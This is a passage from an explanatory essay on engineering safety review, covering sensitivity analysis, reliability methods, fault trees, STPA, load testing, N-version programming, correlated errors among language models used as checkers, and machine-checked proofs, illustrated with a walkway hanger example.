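Analysts often test computer models one input at a time too. *Sensitivity Analysis should go Global* (Tarantola and Saltelli, 2011) calls this the most popular practice in the literature. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses geometry to show how little of the range of possible input combinations it explores.

Suppose a model has two inputs, each scaled to run from −1 to 1. The possible combinations fill a square. Changing one input at a time produces points on a cross through the centre, and the cross fits inside a circle that touches the square's four sides. That circle covers 79% of the square. With three inputs the square becomes a cube and the circle a sphere, which fills 52% of it. For an even number of inputs, k, the share is

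π^(k/2) / (2^k × (k/2)!)

and for ten inputs it is π⁵ / (2¹⁰ × 5!) = 306 / 122,880, or 0.25%. The remaining 99.75% of the space goes unexplored, which Saltelli (2016) compares to total blindness about what the model does when all its inputs can move. Even 0.25% is generous, since the points lie on ten lines and fill no volume at all.

For the hanger's five inputs, the sphere fills 16% of the space. The combination of all five departures is in a corner, 2.2 times as far from the centre as the farthest point a one-at-a-time test would try.

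However, volume is an imperfect measure of what an analyst misses, because many of the corners may be extremely unlikely. An analyst can also work out the corners from separate tests if the effects add or multiply. The hanger's five losses multiply, so multiplying the results of five separate tests would give the correct factor of 1.39. The geometric argument matters more when departures interact, as they did at Champlain Towers South, where extra weight also reduced the slab's capacity.

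Saltelli, Aleksankina and others reviewed highly cited papers and found that 42% did not properly explore the range of inputs. The papers came from many fields, so the figure is only weak evidence about engineering reviews in particular.

### The most likely way to fail

The first-order reliability method searches for the most likely combination of inputs that causes failure. The analyst measures how far each input is from its typical value in standard deviations, so a greater distance means a less likely value. A computer finds the failing combination closest to the point where every input is typical. Its distance from that point is the reliability index.

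Suppose the hanger's five departures are random, each with a standard deviation of 7%, which gave an index of 2.73 in the earlier calculation. The most likely failure then looks like this:

| Input | Value | Chance of a value at least this bad |
|---|---|---|
| Pull of the crowd | 32% above the median | 4% |
| Strength of the rod before any departures | 14% below the median | 10% |
| Each of the five departures | 5% loss | 23% |

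None of these values would alarm a reviewer on its own. An unfavorable departure of 5% or more happens nearly one time in four, and the crowd load is well below the 50% overload considered earlier. The rod breaks because all seven inputs are moderately bad at once.

The search often needs only a few dozen runs of the model, and structural engineers have long used the method. It requires a model that can predict whether a combination is safe or failing, and an estimate of how much each input varies. "First-order" means the method treats the boundary between safe and failing combinations as flat near the point it finds. If the boundary curves sharply there, the failure probability will be wrong. The search can also find one dangerous combination and miss another, so analysts should repeat it from different starting points.

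### Sampling the inputs together

Another approach, called Monte Carlo sampling, is to draw random values for all the inputs at once, run the model and count how often the design fails. It needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary, and the analyst can make inputs rise and fall together. Correlation makes a large difference to the hanger, even if the five departures are as likely to help as to harm.

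| Correlation between each pair of departures | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32% |
| 0.2 | 0.84% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% |

Rare failures take many samples to measure. An intact hanger fails about once in 3,800 cases, and estimating that probability to within about 10% takes about 380,000 samples. A computer can do this in a second if each sample requires only a simple formula, but not if each requires an hour-long simulation.

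The correlations are also hard to know in advance. Tarantola and Saltelli recommend a sampling method that measures each input's influence both alone and in combination with others, but their procedure is for independent inputs. An analyst who used it unchanged would leave out the dependence between departures that makes correlated erosion dangerous. When the correlation is unknown, it is better to try several values, as in the table, and check whether the design is still acceptable at the higher ones.

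### Fault trees and shared causes

Common-cause analysis checks each combination of failures in a fault tree for something the failed parts share, such as a power supply, a room, a manufacturer, a maintenance crew or exposure to the same weather.

In the earlier example of a basement with three flood barriers, each barrier fails in 10% of severe storms, so all three fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of them. Now suppose that the pumps and the motor that closes the door use the same electricity supply, which fails in 5% of storms. A flood then needs only a power cut and a failed wall. The new probability is

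0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1³ = 0.6%

or six times as high. An analyst can find this link by comparing two wiring diagrams.

Fault trees, which are well established in aviation and nuclear power, usually treat each part as either working or failed, so a pump that has lost 7% of its capacity counts as working. To include the loss, the analyst has to convert it into a higher chance of failure in the particular accident being analyzed. A higher average failure rate would hide most of the effect, as it did for the storm barriers.

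### Systems-theoretic hazard analysis

Some accidents happen even though most of the equipment works as designed. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is a method for finding unsafe commands rather than broken parts. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls the system. They then consider four ways each command could be unsafe: the controller does not give it when needed, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Finally, they work out what could cause each of these.

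For the 737 MAX, one unsafe command would be MCAS pushing the nose down when the nose is not too high. One possible cause is a false sensor reading. The analysts would also ask why the pilots might not correct it, and the reasons would include the missing alert, the distraction of the stick shaker and the heavy trim wheel. The analysis would then list assumptions that Boeing assessed separately under the same command. These causes are easy to list in hindsight, but an analyst in 2012 could have left out the trim wheel, as Boeing's simulator did.

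Most of the evidence for STPA comes from case studies that compare the hazards it finds in a system with those found by older methods. These studies can show that STPA finds different problems, but not that it prevents accidents. An STPA analysis takes specialists a lot of time and can produce a very long list of possible causes. It gives no probabilities, so it cannot show whether five losses of 7% are tolerable. STPA is most useful for finding which assumptions to check together, so that someone can then calculate their combined effect.

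### Testing the whole assembly

A load test does not require anyone to know about the departures. If a contractor loads the walkway until a hanger carries 75 kilonewtons and the hanger holds, it can bear at least that load, even if the drawings and certificates are wrong.

The test has to include the whole walkway. Suppose engineers choose a test load that would put 75 kilonewtons on each hanger if the walkway were built as designed. On the earlier assumptions, a hanger with all five departures breaks in 73% of such tests, while a sound one breaks in 0.8%. If the engineers pull the same hanger's rod with 75 kilonewtons in a laboratory, it breaks in only 28% of tests. The laboratory test includes the weak steel, thin rod and revised end detail, but not the heavy floor or the uneven sharing of the weight.

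Load tests are expensive, and a severe one can damage a sound structure. They also cover only the scenario tested, on the day of the test, so a walkway that passes could still be vulnerable to fire or later corrosion. Engineers cannot run a realistic test of some scenarios, such as a broken main pipe in a working reactor, so they have to test copies or simulate the event, and a simulation can leave out a factor that determines the outcome.

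### Independent checkers

Asking a second person to repeat a calculation is probably the most common safeguard in engineering. It works best if the two people make different mistakes. Software engineers once hoped to get the same benefit from "N-version programming", in which separate teams each write their own version of a program and a computer takes the majority answer. If each of three programs fails once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in a million.

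*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each student worked alone from the same specification. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared their answers with those of a trusted version.

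Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from the individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and these tended to be subtler than the others. Some programmers checked only one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. The researchers suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people get them wrong, or that testing removes the individual mistakes and leaves the shared ones. They did not blame the specification, which others had already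 used and corrected.

The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it so strongly that the researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers had claimed only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

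Independence is even harder to establish for very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence in such systems. The aviation limit for catastrophic failures, for example, is one per billion flight hours, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

### Shared errors among language models

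Second opinions from AI cost little, so a company could ask a dozen models to check the same design. Researchers have recently measured how much the mistakes of AI models overlap.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the original specification and varied the agent, the model and the programming language. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. In a million cases, at least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The ratio of actual to expected joint failures was lower than in 1986, but one very poor program inflated the expected number. Among programs in any single language, joint failures were at least 17 times as common as expected.

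Many of the agents made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are nearly in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that took a majority vote. It was especially good at overruling the worst program, which failed 10,469 times on its own, and no group of three failed more than 419 times. But voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared.

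Other tests gave less encouraging results. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. The programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. This is a bad sign for safety reviews, because failure scenarios are usually edge cases too.

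More accurate models do not necessarily make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This agreement was greater between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

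Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that also applies to human reviewers. If two reviewers miss a share p₁ and p₂ of all flaws, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of flaws. If their errors were independent, both would miss 1% of flaws, but with a correlation of 0.36, both miss 4.2%. Choosing a second reviewer who is less similar to the first, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 3.3%. Choosing instead a second reviewer who misses only 5% of flaws, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 2.9%.

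Gorbett and colleagues used models' internal activity to judge whether the models accepted true and false claims, and found a correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the models' activity. They also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provides only about two votes' worth of independent information.

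None of these experiments involved engineering drawings or safety margins, and some used older models. Still, they are a good reason not to count agreement among several models as separate confirmations. A check by a different method, such as a hand calculation or a physical test, is less likely to repeat the same error.

Disagreement may be more informative than the majority's answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, however, at least one model was right. In a safety review, one model's objection should therefore prompt a recalculation even if the other 14 find no problem. This would cause many false alarms, but a recalculation is usually a small burden compared with a collapse.

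### Machine-checked proof

A mathematical proof can cover every combination of inputs at once. Someone states a property precisely, a person or an AI writes a proof, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. Nobody has to trust the proof's author, so an AI's tendency to repeat other models' mistakes matters much less.

Until recently such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. The proofs show that each of 239 test programs that use the libraries will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any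 input smaller than 64 megabytes. Ordinary testing could try only a tiny fraction of those inputs.

The result assumes that each program runs one task at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. If the model differs from the real machine, the guarantee may not hold. The proofs also do not rule out other kinds of bug, so a library that never crashes could still return wrong answers.

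Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop describing software as "formally verified" and name the verified properties instead. The proof needs no outside review, but the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker do. AI has made this review harder by producing proofs much faster than people can examine what they state. Claude wrote about a billion lines for the Anthropic project.

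For the hanger, an engineer could prove that any single departure of up to 7% leaves a factor of safety of at least 1.80. The proof would be correct, but the engineer would still miss the danger of the departures combining, as the five reviewers did. A more useful statement would allow all five departures at once. An engineer who tried to prove it would fail, and would see from the failure what was wrong. Any such proof would still rest on assumed numbers, so someone would have to measure the steel to show that it is no more than 7% weaker than the design assumed.

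### Scenarios that nobody lists

None of these methods can find a failure scenario that nobody lists. A register has no entry for a departure that matters only in an unlisted scenario, and a simulation applies only the loads it is given. For example, ERCOT's worst case left out low wind, and Spain's N-1 checks could not show a cascade of overvoltage disconnections.

Reviewers can add to the list by talking to operators and maintenance workers, who often know about conditions that designers never considered, and by reading records of near misses. They can also work backward from the failure. For example, an engineer can reduce a hanger's strength in the model until the walkway falls, note how large a loss that takes, and then ask colleagues in other disciplines what could cause it. They might suggest road salt, a welding repair or a marching band.

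Some protection works even against causes that are not on the list of failure scenarios. Reinforcement that holds a damaged slab together helps whether the damage came from corrosion, a vehicle or a design error. Similarly, engineers can design a walkway to survive the loss of any one hanger without predicting why a hanger might break. An engineer who removes such a margin because it isn't needed in any listed scenario is assuming the list is complete.
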